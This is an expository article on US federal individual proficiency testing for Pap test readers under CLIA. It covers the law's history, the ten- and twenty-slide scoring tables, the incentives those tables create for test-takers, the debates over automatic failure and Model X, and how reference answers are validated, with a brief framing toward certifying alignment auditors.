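# Testing each Pap test reader: individual proficiency testing in gynecologic cytology, and what it implies for certifying alignment auditors

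## How Pap tests are read, and why the law tests each reader

Cytology proficiency testing is a yearly examination that United States law requires of everyone who reads Pap tests. A Pap test screens for cervical cancer and the cell changes that precede it. A clinician collects cells from the cervix, a laboratory stains them on a glass slide, and a trained reader examines the slide under a microscope. In the proficiency test, the reader examines a set of slides for which the testers already have the answers, and is graded on the results. Readers who fail three times in a row must stop reading patients' slides until they complete more training and pass. The requirement comes from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the US law on clinical laboratories, and has applied nationwide since 2005. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces it.

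The law is unusual in testing each reader. Regulators normally check a medical laboratory by sending it samples with known values and grading the results, regardless of who produced them. In cytology, the study of cells under the microscope, the grade goes to a named person, who keeps the same federal test number when changing employers.

### From the slide to the report

A cytotechnologist, a technologist with special training in cytology, reads each slide first, moving field by field through many thousands of ordinary cells. If nothing looks wrong, the cytotechnologist reports the slide as negative and the case ends there. If some cells look abnormal, the cytotechnologist marks them with dots and passes the slide to a pathologist, the physician who gives the final interpretation. The pathologist may look only at the dotted cells or re-examine the whole slide.

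A small group of pathologists, called primary screening pathologists, screen slides themselves without a cytotechnologist. *National Cytology Proficiency Testing Update* (Wiseman, 2006), a set of CMS slides, reports that 12,786 people had taken the first national test by the end of January 2006, which gives a fair picture of who does this work. About 51% were cytotechnologists, 45% were pathologists who read slides after a cytotechnologist had screened them, and fewer than 4% were primary screening pathologists.

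About 5% of the slides a reader sees in an average workday are abnormal, according to a federal official's declaration cited in *Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen v. US Department of Health* (Wald, 1996), an appeals court opinion on the speed of the test. Federal rules cap the work at 100 slides a day, so even a cytotechnologist at the legal maximum would see only about five abnormal slides a day. Because cytotechnologists send pathologists little besides the suspicious slides, roughly nine in ten slides never reach a pathologist.

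A physician rechecks a false alarm but usually doesn't recheck a missed lesion, because the slide has been filed as negative. Laboratories must rescreen 10% of the slides they call normal, but this finds few of the misses. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 1,000 slides, 50 of them abnormal, and misses five. A random tenth of the negatives will contain, on average, half of one missed slide. James Little, a pathologist who advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told the federal Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC) that abnormal smears are too uncommon for a 10% rescreen to be the most effective way of finding the misses (*Summary Report*, 2006).

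Reading a slide takes two skills. The first is finding the abnormal cells, which may be a handful in a crowded field. The second is interpreting them, which means telling a real lesion from cells that infection or healing has distorted and judging how serious the lesion is. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), a proposed rule, calls the first "locator skills." A person can be strong in one skill and weak in the other, and a test can easily end up measuring only one. When CLIAC looked at three computer-based prototypes in March 1996, its members thought them adequate for testing identification but asked the CDC to keep working on one that would test whether people could locate the cells. A pathologist who reviews a slide after a cytotechnologist relies mostly on interpretation, because the cytotechnologist has already marked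 suspect cells with dots, while a cytotechnologist or a primary screening pathologist needs both skills.

Each slide on the proficiency test has one of four answers, taken from the 1988 version of the Bethesda System, a standard vocabulary for Pap test reports.

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory | The slide is unfit to read |
| Negative | No lesion; includes infection and the changes that come with irritation or repair |
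| LSIL | A low-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion, including the changes that human papillomavirus causes |
| HSIL | A high-grade lesion (moderate or severe dysplasia, or carcinoma in situ) or cancer, which needs prompt follow-up and treatment |

Dysplasia is disordered growth that can precede cancer, and carcinoma in situ is the stage just before invasion. The worst error is to answer "negative" for a slide in the bottom row, because in ordinary work a woman with a serious lesion would then receive a normal result.

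### What the statute requires

CLIA contains two proficiency testing requirements, which apply to different parties. The general requirement, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), applies to laboratories. Every quarter, a laboratory must take a test for each kind of examination for which it holds a certificate. The Secretary of Health and Human Services may reduce the frequency for technical and scientific reasons, but to no less than twice a year, and may exempt an examination for which nobody can reasonably develop a test. The laboratory must treat the test samples the way it treats patients' samples, and it bears the consequences if it performs badly.

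A few paragraphs later, the law requires the Secretary to set standards for "periodic confirmation and evaluation of the proficiency of individuals" who screen or interpret cytological preparations. The testing must include announced and unannounced tests at the workplace and be done, "to the extent practicable, under normal working conditions". The words "screening or interpreting" cover both cytotechnologists and pathologists. Congress left the department to decide how often to test, how many slides a test should contain and what counts as a pass.

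Individual testing is one of eight measures Congress ordered, and Congress did not expect a periodic test to be enough by itself. It also ordered a limit on the number of slides a person may screen in 24 hours, and records of each person's slides and hours. Laboratories would have to rescreen some negative slides and, whenever a patient had a new abnormal result, recheck her earlier slides. Other measures covered badly prepared slides, the storage of old slides, and inspections by people able to judge cytology.

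The law tests Pap readers individually, rather than only testing the laboratory, because the result on a Pap slide is one person's judgment. For many blood tests, the measurement comes from an instrument and a procedure, so a sample with a known value checks the whole process at once. But a laboratory with nine good Pap readers and one poor one could produce a respectable average while the poor reader kept missing lesions on slides that no colleague would see again. CMS later had some evidence for this concern from Maryland, which tested its readers years before the rest of the country. Certain people and subgroups there, such as pathologists working without cytotechnologists, failed more often than others, and CMS thought that laboratory-wide scores would probably have hidden them.

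A fair reply is that patients receive the laboratory's report, not the cytotechnologist's opinion. When a pathologist corrects a cytotechnologist's overcall, the team has worked even though one member erred. But this reply is strongest for slides that two people read. Only one person reads the large majority of slides, and that person's judgment becomes the laboratory's report.

### The case Congress made in 1988

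In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* published articles that traced missed cancers to overworked and poorly trained Pap test readers, and both houses of Congress held hearings the following spring. Before then the federal government had regulated only the laboratories that took Medicare payments or received samples across state lines. The House committee found a total absence of regulation for tens of thousands of other laboratories. *Consumer Federation of America v. Dept. of Health* (Kessler, 1995), the trial court's opinion in the same lawsuit, quoted the committee's list of major problems, which included ineffective proficiency testing, inadequate oversight of screening for cervical cancer, and conflicts of interest that sometimes compromised the quality of testing.

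Witnesses told Congress that many laboratories employed inadequately trained Pap test readers and made them work at two to three times the recommended maximum rate. According to Wald's summary of the committee reports, this led to many false negatives, which contributed to needless suffering and to the deaths of women whose cancers went untreated.

The strongest argument for testing each reader begins with the purpose of the Pap test, which is to catch early signs of cervical cancer while treatment is still simple. The cancer usually takes years to develop, and a false negative wastes that time. The patient feels well, her doctor files the report, and nobody has any reason to look at the slide again. The CDC has pointed out that the test's success adds to the danger, because women and their doctors trust it. The reader who makes the error doesn't ordinarily learn of it. Neither does the laboratory,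 which saves money by working faster and may see no difference in its records. Someone from outside therefore has to test each reader on slides with known answers, because there is hardly any other way to learn who is missing lesions before women fall ill.

Both committees accepted that a proficiency test for cytology did not yet exist, but neither considered that a reason not to require one. The House committee wrote that it did not want the Secretary to exempt a kind of test "merely because such testing is not currently available", or because experts found it hard to agree on the best method. It instructed the Secretary to "develop, or foster the development of, a proficiency test for cytology slides". The Senate committee was particularly concerned that cytology had no national testing system, and warned that having no federal requirement "may endanger the health of American women". The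 bill included individual testing by August, when the Senate committee approved it. *Senate Panel Backs Stricter Medical Lab Rules* (1988), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, listed among the bill's provisions a means of testing individual technicians and judging laboratories' overall performance. CLIA became law on 31 October 1988.

Not all the evidence pointed to testing individual readers, though. Much of the testimony was about excessive pace and poor training, which are faults of management, and the cap on slides addresses pace directly. A reader may do well on a test in quiet conditions and still miss lesions at the end of a day with too many slides. Congress presumably had this in mind when it asked for testing under normal working conditions.

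People can also overstate how many cancers misreading causes. At the 2006 CLIAC meeting, one member said that 90% of cervical cancers occur in women who have never had a Pap test, have not had one for five years, or had an abnormal result that was mismanaged, and that errors of interpretation account for 5% to 10% of missed cases. This limits what any test of readers can achieve. It is a weaker objection to what Congress did in 1988, because by 2006 laboratories had worked under CLIA's other rules for over a decade, and a CDC official told the same meeting that those rules had already improved the quality of cytology.

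### Sixteen years without a national test

New York State had been testing readers with glass slides long before 1988. It mandated a program in 1964 and was running annual on-site tests by 1968. Testing on a larger scale was difficult because a Pap slide holds one woman's cells and cannot be duplicated, whereas a manufacturer can prepare a large batch of a blood sample and send the same material to every laboratory. Each test slide also needs a reference interpretation, which is the answer the test will treat as correct, and a slide that shows a lesion needs a biopsy to support that answer.

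The department published its first proposal on 21 May 1990. Each reader would take a 20-slide test twice a year, with a passing score of 80%. Every laboratory would have one unannounced test on its premises, and every state at least four announced ones. Anyone who failed would have 500 of their slides rescreened. The department received some 900 letters in response. Commenters objected to testing individuals instead of laboratories, to testing on site instead of by mail, and to grading pathologists and cytotechnologists the same way.

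The final rule of 28 February 1992 was lighter in most respects. It required a test of ten slides once a year, though it raised the passing score to 90%. The department took its scoring system and time limits from Maryland's state program. It said it had halved the number of slides because of cost and because enough good slides for a national program were hard to find. Nearly 300 further comments arrived, most of them hostile, and some commenters said that nobody could test individuals nationwide with glass slides.

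For a while, events supported their view. Officials estimated that a national program would need 26,000 slides with reference interpretations. These would fill 2,600 boxes of ten, about one box for every five people who took the test in 2005. In March 1993 the CDC invited contractors to bid on procuring the slides. Nobody bid, but several professional organizations wrote in to repeat that the plan was infeasible for both logistical and financial reasons.

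That December, CLIAC recommended research on alternatives to glass slides and rule changes to permit them. It also wanted Congress to amend the statute so that cytology proficiency tests would apply to the laboratory as a whole, as in other specialties, but Congress did not amend it. The CDC paid for work on computer-based tests and built its own prototype, but switching to images would have required a new rule, and the 1992 rule stayed in force.

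Wisconsin and Maryland applied in 1993 to run approved programs. Wisconsin withdrew in October 1994 because it could not find enough slides even for its own readers. Maryland won approval in May 1994 and began testing under the federal rule in 1995. Its program covered everyone who read Pap tests from Maryland residents, including readers in other states, but it did not have enough slides to expand further. Because there was no national program, the department moved the enrollment deadline from 1 January 1994 to 1 January 1995 and required people to enroll only if an approved program was available in the state where they worked. The legal duty therefore had no effect on nearly everyone outside Maryland's program.

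The College of American Pathologists (CAP), the pathologists' professional body, applied in 1997 and sent further versions until 2004, but none met the requirements. In March 2004 a much less prominent organization, the Midwest Institute for Medical Education in Indianapolis, submitted an application, and CMS approved it the same year. The duty to enroll depended on whether a program was available, so this approval brought it into effect nationwide. National testing began on 1 January 2005, just over sixteen years after Congress asked for it.

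The Institute went on to test all but about 500 of the 12,786 people in Wiseman's count. Glass slides could therefore support a national test of individuals, although critics had said they never could. The critics were right about the difficulty, which lasted longer than Congress can have expected.

### The first national tests

In November 2004 CAP asked the department for a one-year moratorium on enrollment in the Institute's program. CAP and the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP), which both had applications pending, also asked CMS to speed up its reviews so that they could offer their own tests from January. CMS did so, but neither application met the requirements. Testing went ahead with two approved providers, the Institute and the State of Maryland.

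CMS softened the start instead of delaying it. In December 2004 it told the state agencies that inspect laboratories to take an educational approach at first, and to impose no sanctions on a laboratory that met three dates:

- by 30 June 2005, everyone who read Pap tests there had enrolled in an approved program;
- by 2 April 2006, each of them had taken the test at least once;
- by 31 December 2006, each had a passing score.

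In a letter to laboratory directors the following month, CMS (2005) promised to make the year "as educational as possible" for people who enrolled and took the test on time. But it gave 31 December 2005 as the last day for a first attempt, three months earlier than the date in the instructions to inspectors.

The leniency concerned the laboratory's certificate, and a reader who failed still had to follow the sequence of retests and extra training. CMS's 2009 memorandum to the state agencies, *Publication of Proposed Regulations for Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing (PT)*, extended the same approach to a fifth year of testing. Laboratories that failed to enroll their readers, or to have them tested and retested, could be fined up to $10,000, lose permission to do cytology and, in serious cases, stop receiving Medicare and Medicaid payments for the work.

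Laboratories and their staff complied quickly, considering the opposition. Eleven laboratories had still not enrolled at the end of 2005, but by 19 June 2006 every person covered by the 2005 requirement had enrolled and taken the test. CAP won approval to offer the test in September 2005 and began testing in January 2006, and ASCP bought the Institute's program that February. In 2009 CMS listed three approved programs. CAP's and ASCP's were open to laboratories nationwide, while Maryland's was still limited to people who read Pap tests from that state's residents.

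In 1988, Congress gave the department the problem of how to test one person's judgment. The same problem now arises for alignment auditors, the people who examine AI models for hidden or harmful tendencies.

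## The rules of the test: ten slides, four attempts and the scoring table

The rules that CMS began to enforce nationwide in 2005 date from 1992 and still apply. Section 493.855 of the federal regulations covers the duties of laboratories and their readers, and section 493.945 covers the slides and the grading. On 13 August 2026 the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, showed no amendment to section 493.855 since December 1994. The department amended section 493.945 in December 2023, but the scoring tables match those in an older copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*, and the only visible difference is a cross-reference. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* lists CAP and ASCP as the approved cytology programs, and Maryland's program is no longer listed.

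### Who must take the test

Section 493.855 requires everyone who examines Pap tests for patients to take the test each year and pass it, with no exemptions. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and CLIA Programs* (2006), a set of questions and answers for laboratories, applies this requirement to temporary staff and locums (physicians who stand in for absent colleagues), but not to people who read only other kinds of cytology specimen. A reader who works for several laboratories takes the test at one of them, and the directors of all the laboratories receive the result.

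In practice some newcomers are exempt. Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014), who worked on CAP's program, list pathologists in training, pathologists in their first year of practice, and cytotechnologists in the calendar year in which they pass ASCP's certification examination. They are presumably exempt because they have only just trained or taken other examinations. A pathologist can therefore work for up to a year without taking the test, which is a little odd because Congress passed the law partly in response to badly trained readers.

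Someone who reads Pap tests in January and February and then stops must still pass that year's proficiency test, although Crothers and colleagues expect the authorities to waive the requirement for a person who retires or dies before the test. A laboratory that hires a reader after its own test date must make sure the new employee takes the test before the year ends.

### From the first test to the fourth

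The laboratory normally gets at least 30 days' notice. Programs must also be able to test without notice when CMS asks, but CMS told readers to expect an announced test in most cases.

The reader has two hours to examine ten glass slides. Each set must include at least one slide from each of the four categories (unsatisfactory, negative, LSIL and HSIL), and the program chooses the other six. Cytotechnologists and primary screening pathologists work from unmarked slides. A pathologist who normally reads after a cytotechnologist may choose a set that a cytotechnologist from the same laboratory has already screened and marked with dots, and also sees that cytotechnologist's answers. A reader who scores 90 or more out of 100 passes and is not tested again until the next year.

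A reader who scores less than 90 enters the following sequence:

| Attempt | Slides and time | What follows a score below 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 slides, 2 hours | A retest within 45 days of the notice of failure |
| 2 | 10 slides, 2 hours | Remedial training in the area of failure; somebody else re-examines every Pap slide the reader evaluates from then on |
| 3 | 20 slides, 4 hours | The reader stops examining Pap slides at once and takes at least 35 hours of formal education |
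| 4 and later | 20 slides, 4 hours | The reader stays off Pap slides and may try again |

A first failure has no effect on the reader's daily work. At the legal maximum of 100 slides a day, a cytotechnologist could screen about 3,000 slides between the notice and the retest without any extra check. The rule-makers evidently treated one bad result on ten slides as weak evidence, which is reasonable given how much chance affects such a short test.

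The first protection for patients comes with the second failure. The laboratory must have the reader's slides re-examined from the notice of failure until the reader passes the 20-slide test, and CMS specifies that the person who re-examines them must have passed in the current year. Crothers and colleagues describe a broader review that covers the reader's cases for that year up to the point of failure, but the regulation doesn't require this. It covers only slides that the reader evaluates after the notice, so a woman whose slide the same person read a month earlier has no federal right to a second look. The final rule dropped the 500-slide rescreen that the 1990 draft had proposed.

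After a third failure, the reader must stop reading Pap slides. The 35 hours of education must cover examining gynecologic slides, and the program must offer another 20-slide test within 45 days after the reader completes them. CMS confirms that a reader may keep retaking the test indefinitely. The law can therefore bar a person from reading Pap slides for years, but the exclusion never becomes permanent.

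Some smaller rules keep readers from avoiding a test or retest. An unexcused absence from the annual test counts as a zero, but readers who miss it because of illness, a death in the family or leave the laboratory had already approved get a make-up date. Readers must take the first test by 31 December and finish any retests by 2 April of the following year, and they can't switch programs partway through. According to Crothers and colleagues, someone who fails one year must pass the outstanding test before taking the next year's.

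CMS can sanction the laboratory for failing to have people tested or retested, or for skipping the remedial steps. The reader's penalty is losing Pap slide work, which is presumably most of the job for many cytotechnologists.

Because the scores are confidential, several members at CLIAC's June 2006 meeting worried that another laboratory might unknowingly hire a reader who had failed four times. They suggested that employers ask applicants for written permission to obtain their scores from the testing program. Judith Yost of CMS replied that inspectors would know, at least laboratory by laboratory, who had not passed.

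### The two scoring tables

Each slide on the ten-slide test is worth up to 10 points, so the total is also the percentage score. Pathologists, whom the regulation calls technical supervisors, have a separate scoring table from cytotechnologists. Both tables come from the eCFR, with category names replacing the letters A to D. Rows show the reference interpretation, and columns show the examinee's answer.

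**Cytotechnologist, ten slides**

| Correct answer | Unsatisfactory | Negative | LSIL | HSIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsatisfactory | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| LSIL | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| HSIL | 0 | −5 | 10 | 10 |

**Pathologist, ten slides**

| Correct answer | Unsatisfactory | Negative | LSIL | HSIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsatisfactory | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
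| LSIL | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| HSIL | 0 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

Both tables are meant to take off more points the further an answer is from the correct one, and more still when the lesion is severe. They differ because cytotechnologists and pathologists do different jobs. A cytotechnologist has to notice that something may be wrong and pass the slide on, so either abnormal answer earns full marks for any lesion, and calling a normal slide abnormal still earns half. A pathologist has to name the lesion, and CMS explained that it scores physicians more strictly because they bear final responsibility for every diagnosis the laboratory makes.

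The pass mark is 90, so an examinee can lose ten points and still pass. The table below shows how many points an examinee loses for different errors if every other slide is right.

| Error | Cytotechnologist | Pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Calls one LSIL slide negative | 90, passes | 90, passes |
| Calls one HSIL slide negative | 85, fails | 85, fails |
| Calls one HSIL slide unsatisfactory | 90, passes | 90, passes |
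| Calls one negative slide HSIL | 95, passes | 90, passes |
| Calls two negative slides HSIL | 90, passes | 80, fails |
| Confuses LSIL with HSIL on three slides | 100, passes | 85, fails |

Readers call the 85 in the second row the automatic failure. Nine correct answers earn 90 points and the missed lesion subtracts five, so a reader who misses it fails even with every other slide correct.

The rule-makers deliberately carried this over to the 20-slide test. Each slide is worth at most 5 points, and nearly every entry in the two tables is half its ten-slide value. If they had also halved the penalty for calling an HSIL slide negative, to −2.5, a reader who made that error once and got the other 19 slides right would score 92.5 and pass. They doubled it to −10 instead, so the same reader scores 85 and fails. Other errors count for less on the longer test, where a pathologist can confuse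 LSIL with HSIL four times and still pass with 90.

### What the scoring rewards

Examinees who know the tables can use them. Take a slide that is certainly either negative or HSIL, and let *p* be the examinee's estimate of the chance that it is HSIL. A cytotechnologist can expect these points:

- for the answer "HSIL", 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p*
- for the answer "negative", −5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 15*p*

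Calling the slide HSIL and calling it negative have the same expected score when *p*, the chance of HSIL, is 0.25. Above 25%, a cytotechnologist does better to call the slide HSIL, even if it is more likely to be negative. A pathologist scores no points for a false alarm, so calling HSIL is worth 10*p*, while calling the slide negative is still worth 10 − 15*p*. This raises the threshold to 40%. On the 20-slide test, the heavier penalty for missing HSIL lowers the thresholds to about 14% for a cytotechnologist and 25% for a pathologist.

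A lean toward "HSIL" may be reasonable, because the tables reproduce some of the caution that the job calls for. Someone who screens real slides should also refer a doubtful one, presumably at far less than a 25% chance of a serious lesion.

However, expected points understate the incentive, because 90 and 100 are both passing scores. Consider a pathologist who is sure of nine slides but can't decide whether the tenth is negative or HSIL. If she wrongly calls it HSIL, she still passes with 90, but if she wrongly calls it negative, she fails with 85. Her best answer is therefore HSIL, however small the chance that it is correct. A cytotechnologist can play safe in this way on two slides and still pass, but one who called every slide abnormal would score only 75 on a set with five abnormal slides.

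The category rule also gives examinees a hint, because each set must contain at least one HSIL slide. An examinee who finds none knows they have made a mistake and can go back to the most suspicious slide. A day's routine work may include no HSIL slides, so finding none doesn't show that the reader missed one.

The answer "unsatisfactory" is useful too. A pathologist who can't decide between negative and LSIL is certain to get five points by calling the slide unsatisfactory, and can do this twice and still pass. On an HSIL slide, "unsatisfactory" loses ten points and "negative" loses fifteen, which is the difference between passing and failing for someone with no other errors. This makes some medical sense, because a woman with an unsatisfactory slide has to come back for another Pap test instead of being sent home with a negative result, but a pathologist who calls a readable cancer slide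 unsatisfactory hasn't shown much skill.

A pass is supposed to show that someone can find and recognize lesions, but to some degree it also reflects whether they have studied the scoring tables.

### Should one missed lesion fail a reader?

The −5 for calling an HSIL slide negative changes the result only for a reader who earned full marks on the other nine slides. If that error earned zero points, as calling an LSIL slide negative does, this reader would score 90 and pass. A reader who had lost even five points elsewhere would still fail, with 85 or less. Critics objected to the penalty on behalf of readers who made only that one error.

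The number of such people is hard to establish. At the 2006 meeting, a CLIAC member asked how many examinees had failed for this reason alone. Devery Howerton, a CDC official who presented an analysis of Maryland's results from 1998 to 2004, replied that automatic failure had occurred with 11% of cytotechnologists and 7% of pathologists. The meeting summary doesn't give the denominator, and the meaning of these figures depends heavily on it.

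If 11% of cytotechnologists failed automatically in a given year, that was far above the later national failure rate on the first test, which Crothers and colleagues put at about 3% a year for all causes once it had settled. If Howerton meant 11% of the cytotechnologists who failed, then about nine in ten failures had other causes, which would be surprising because cytotechnologists have few other ways to lose more than ten points. She may also have counted everyone who failed automatically at least once in the seven years. An annual chance of about 1.7% would produce 11% over seven tests, which would fit reasonably well with the later national rate. This last reading seems the most plausible, but it is a guess, and Maryland's percentages alone are not enough to support an argument about the automatic failure.

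The argument for the rule is that calling a high-grade lesion negative is the most serious error a reader can make. CMS justified treating these lesions separately because of their severity, but the stronger reason seems to be that in ordinary work nobody would investigate further after the wrong answer. It would be hard to explain to patients why someone could pass the test after such an error, and several CLIAC members warned the committee to keep public perception in mind. Another member feared that softer scoring would leave some people misreading slides without being retrained.

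The critics' best reply is that a single slide can prove little. A CLIAC workgroup of pathologists and cytotechnologists, chaired by Diane Solomon of the National Cancer Institute, thought it too punitive to fail anyone over one slide. A committee member asked how a competent person could miss an HSIL slide when ASCP required five reviewers to agree on it and a biopsy to support it. Thomas Bonfiglio, the medical director of ASCP's program, answered that cytology is subjective and that even one person's readings of the same material vary. By then, ASCP had also tested each slide on at least 40 readers and checked that at least 90% of them agreed on it. Even under this demanding standard, up to one reader in ten can disagree with an HSIL slide, and those who call it negative fail the whole test.

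Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, made a bolder but much less persuasive objection on behalf of a consortium of six professional societies. They saw no justification for penalizing a missed HSIL more heavily than a false alarm on a negative slide, and wanted both to earn a pathologist zero. But a false alarm leads to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument, often with a biopsy, which will usually show that nothing serious is wrong, while a missed lesion leads to no examination. They accepted this kind of reasoning elsewhere in the article, when they argued for leniency toward readers who call a negative slide unsatisfactory because the patient only has to come back for another test. If harm to the patient should set the penalty there, it should also set the penalty for missing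 a high-grade lesion.

*On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS* (2009), a summary of CAP's formal comments published in its own magazine, CAP Today, argued that a single error more likely reflects bad luck than incompetence. As evidence, it gave a 9% chance that a competent reader, one who gets 95% of slides right, will fail a ten-slide test. But 9% is the chance that such a reader makes two or more errors. The calculation treats all errors alike and leaves out the automatic failure for calling a high-grade slide negative, so it can't show how often the rule fails competent readers. CAP may still be right about single errors, but it needed a figure for how often competent readers make that mistake.

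### Low grade or high grade

Pathologists also lose five points each time they call an LSIL slide HSIL or the reverse. A pathologist who makes this mistake twice scores 90, and a third mistake means failing the test. A cytotechnologist who gave the same answers would score 100.

The penalty made more sense when the department wrote it. In 1992 a woman with a low-grade result often just had another Pap test later, while a woman with a high-grade result went for colposcopy and biopsy. Then the ASCUS Low-Grade Triage Study (ALTS), a large trial on how to manage mild abnormalities, found that women with a low-grade result had about a 25% risk of having a high-grade lesion. Under new guidelines, both groups went for colposcopy. Birdsong and colleagues pointed out that the scoring still reflected the older practice.

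Competent readers often disagree about where the boundary between categories lies. In the ALTS trial, expert reviewers upheld only 69% of the clinical centers' LSIL readings. At a workshop where readers took a mock proficiency test, agreement was 80% to 90% on the clear cases, but only about 60% of answers were correct on some slides near the border. A pathologist who received three borderline slides could fail without missing any abnormality.

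This is a good argument for a smaller penalty, but not quite for removing it. LSIL and HSIL are still separate results on a real report. When colposcopy finds nothing, doctors follow a woman with an LSIL result less aggressively than one with an HSIL result, so the pathologist's choice still has some effect on her care. Birdsong and colleagues conceded this and proposed halving the penalty, from 5 points to 2.5. Solomon's workgroup could not agree on whether examinees should have to distinguish LSIL from HSIL.

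The workgroup was also divided over whether pathologists and cytotechnologists should have separate tables. The 1990 draft had used one scheme for both, scoring each slide from −1 to 2 points. In 2006, supporters of separate tables argued again that a cytotechnologist's main duty is to refer, while the pathologist makes the decision. Supporters of a single table replied that both groups learn the same criteria for recognizing lesions and that the cytotechnologist's interpretation usually becomes the final one. One testing provider reported that in the previous year's tests, pathologists had given the same answer as their cytotechnologists 90% of the time. Some committee members believed that in many practices the pathologist "rubber stamps" the cytotechnologist's reading. If they were right, a stricter standard for pathologists fits the official division of labor better than the actual one.

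### Model X and the rival tables

CLIAC settled on a compromise it called Model X. This scoring table applied to both professions and was designed for a 20-slide test that readers would take every three years. The workgroup that developed the options had tried not to raise or lower the overall pass rate.

**Model X, 20 slides, both professions**

| Correct answer | Unsatisfactory | Negative | LSIL | HSIL |
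|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsatisfactory | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| LSIL | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| HSIL | 0 | −5 | 5 | 5 |

A reader who calls one HSIL slide negative loses ten points, five for the missing credit and five for the penalty, which leaves exactly 90 if the other 19 answers are right. A second error of almost any kind means a retest, and two missed high-grade lesions give 80. The member who moved to keep the −5 wanted a penalty in proportion to the mistake, but didn't want one slide to decide the result. Another member observed that a set of 20 might easily contain several HSIL slides, which would help to show whether a reader had a problem with them. Lengthening the test seems a better answer to the critics than lowering the penalty would have been, because a longer test provides more evidence about the error that matters most.

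Under Model X, nobody loses points for confusing LSIL with HSIL, which helps pathologists. Cytotechnologists would no longer receive half credit for false alarms. Committee members described the result as slightly easier on pathologists and slightly harder on cytotechnologists.

The incentives also change. If a slide is either negative or HSIL, and *p* is the chance that it is HSIL, answering "HSIL" scores 5*p* on average and answering "negative" scores 5 − 10*p*. Both professions therefore score better by answering "HSIL" once *p* exceeds one third. Cytotechnologists need more confidence to give that answer than they do on the current ten-slide test, and pathologists need less. Both need more than they do on the current 20-slide test.

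Model X also closes one of the loopholes. A reader who calls an LSIL slide unsatisfactory gets no points, because the workgroup thought readers should be able to tell a lesion from an unreadable slide and wanted to make the test harder to game. Calling a negative slide unsatisfactory still gets half credit, since the patient would have a repeat test.

The societies' own proposal, which Birdsong and colleagues had published two months before, would have opened that loophole much wider. Besides abolishing the −5 and reducing the LSIL/HSIL penalty, it gave full marks to anyone who called a negative slide unsatisfactory. The trouble appears when one compares the two answers across all four kinds of slide, for either profession:

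| Correct answer | Points for "unsatisfactory" | Points for "negative" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsatisfactory | 10 | 0 |
| Negative | 10 | 10 |
| LSIL | 5 | 0 |
| HSIL | 0 | 0 |

"Unsatisfactory" never earns less than "negative", and on two kinds of slide it earns more. An examinee who understood the table would never have a reason to answer "negative", the answer readers give for most slides in ordinary work. The table's designers presumably didn't intend this. They had good reasons for each change based on its effect on a patient, but the points also have to work together as a test.

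In its 2009 comments, CAP proposed reducing the possible answers to three, according to CAP Today: unsatisfactory, negative, and "epithelial cell abnormality", which would combine LSIL with HSIL and cancer. The test would have 20 slides, one scoring table for both professions, and no automatic failure. CAP argued that the Pap test is a screening test meant to identify women who need further care, that lesions form a continuous range, and that both LSIL and HSIL led to colposcopy, depending on the patient's age. Since 1996, CAP had used three categories in a separate program that compared laboratories, in which those scoring below 90% had to take corrective action.

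With three answers, pathologists would no longer fail over borderline slides on which experts disagree. But a reader who called an invasive cancer negative would lose as many points as one who called a low-grade lesion negative, although low-grade lesions frequently disappear without treatment. CLIAC's Model X gives full marks for either abnormal answer, as CAP wanted, so confusing LSIL with HSIL is not penalized, but it still deducts more when the reader misses the lesion most likely to kill.

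## Who decides the correct answer for a slide

The scoring tables compare each reader's answer with a correct one. A testing program has to establish that correct answer by asking people to read the slide, and those people belong to the professions that the test will grade. If the reference interpretation they settle on is wrong, or if it is right but many competent readers would miss it, good readers will fail.

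### Three pathologists and a biopsy

The 1992 rule sets two conditions, both still in the Code of Federal Regulations. At least three physicians certified in anatomic pathology, the diagnosis of disease from cells and tissue, must agree unanimously on the category of every slide. A tissue biopsy must also confirm any premalignant or malignant lesion. The program can rely on the original biopsy report or have a certified pathologist re-examine the biopsy.

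According to CMS, the 1990 draft would have required at least five physicians to review each slide and 80% of them to agree, so one of five could dissent. Requiring all of three reviewers to agree is somewhat stricter. If each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of giving the reference interpretation, all three will give it 73% of the time, while at least four out of five will do so 92% of the time.

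Even so, three people are a very small sample of the profession. If one competent reader in five would misread a slide, the chance that three such readers all give the reference interpretation is 0.8³, or 51%, so about half of such slides would be approved. Birdsong and colleagues also describe the three experienced pathologists who approved slides for CAP's educational program as "unmasked". This presumably means that they knew the donating laboratory's diagnosis, and agreeing with a diagnosis is easier than reaching it independently.

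The biopsy helps with only two of the four answers. Nobody takes a biopsy to confirm that a slide is negative or unfit to read, so the reference interpretation in those categories is what the pathologists agreed on. Even for a lesion, the biopsy comes from the woman's cervix, so it can show that she had a high-grade lesion but not that enough abnormal cells reached the slide for a careful reader to find them.

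### Trying the slide on working readers

Field validation deals with this problem by trying the slide on ordinary readers before anyone's result depends on it. CAP was well placed to do this because it had been circulating slides to laboratories in an educational program since 1989. Birdsong and colleagues list its three main criteria:

- at least 20 readers have answered;
- at least 90% of the answers fall in the correct one of three groups: unsatisfactory, negative (including infection and repair), or abnormal (LSIL, HSIL and cancer);
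- the standard error of that percentage is 0.05 or less.

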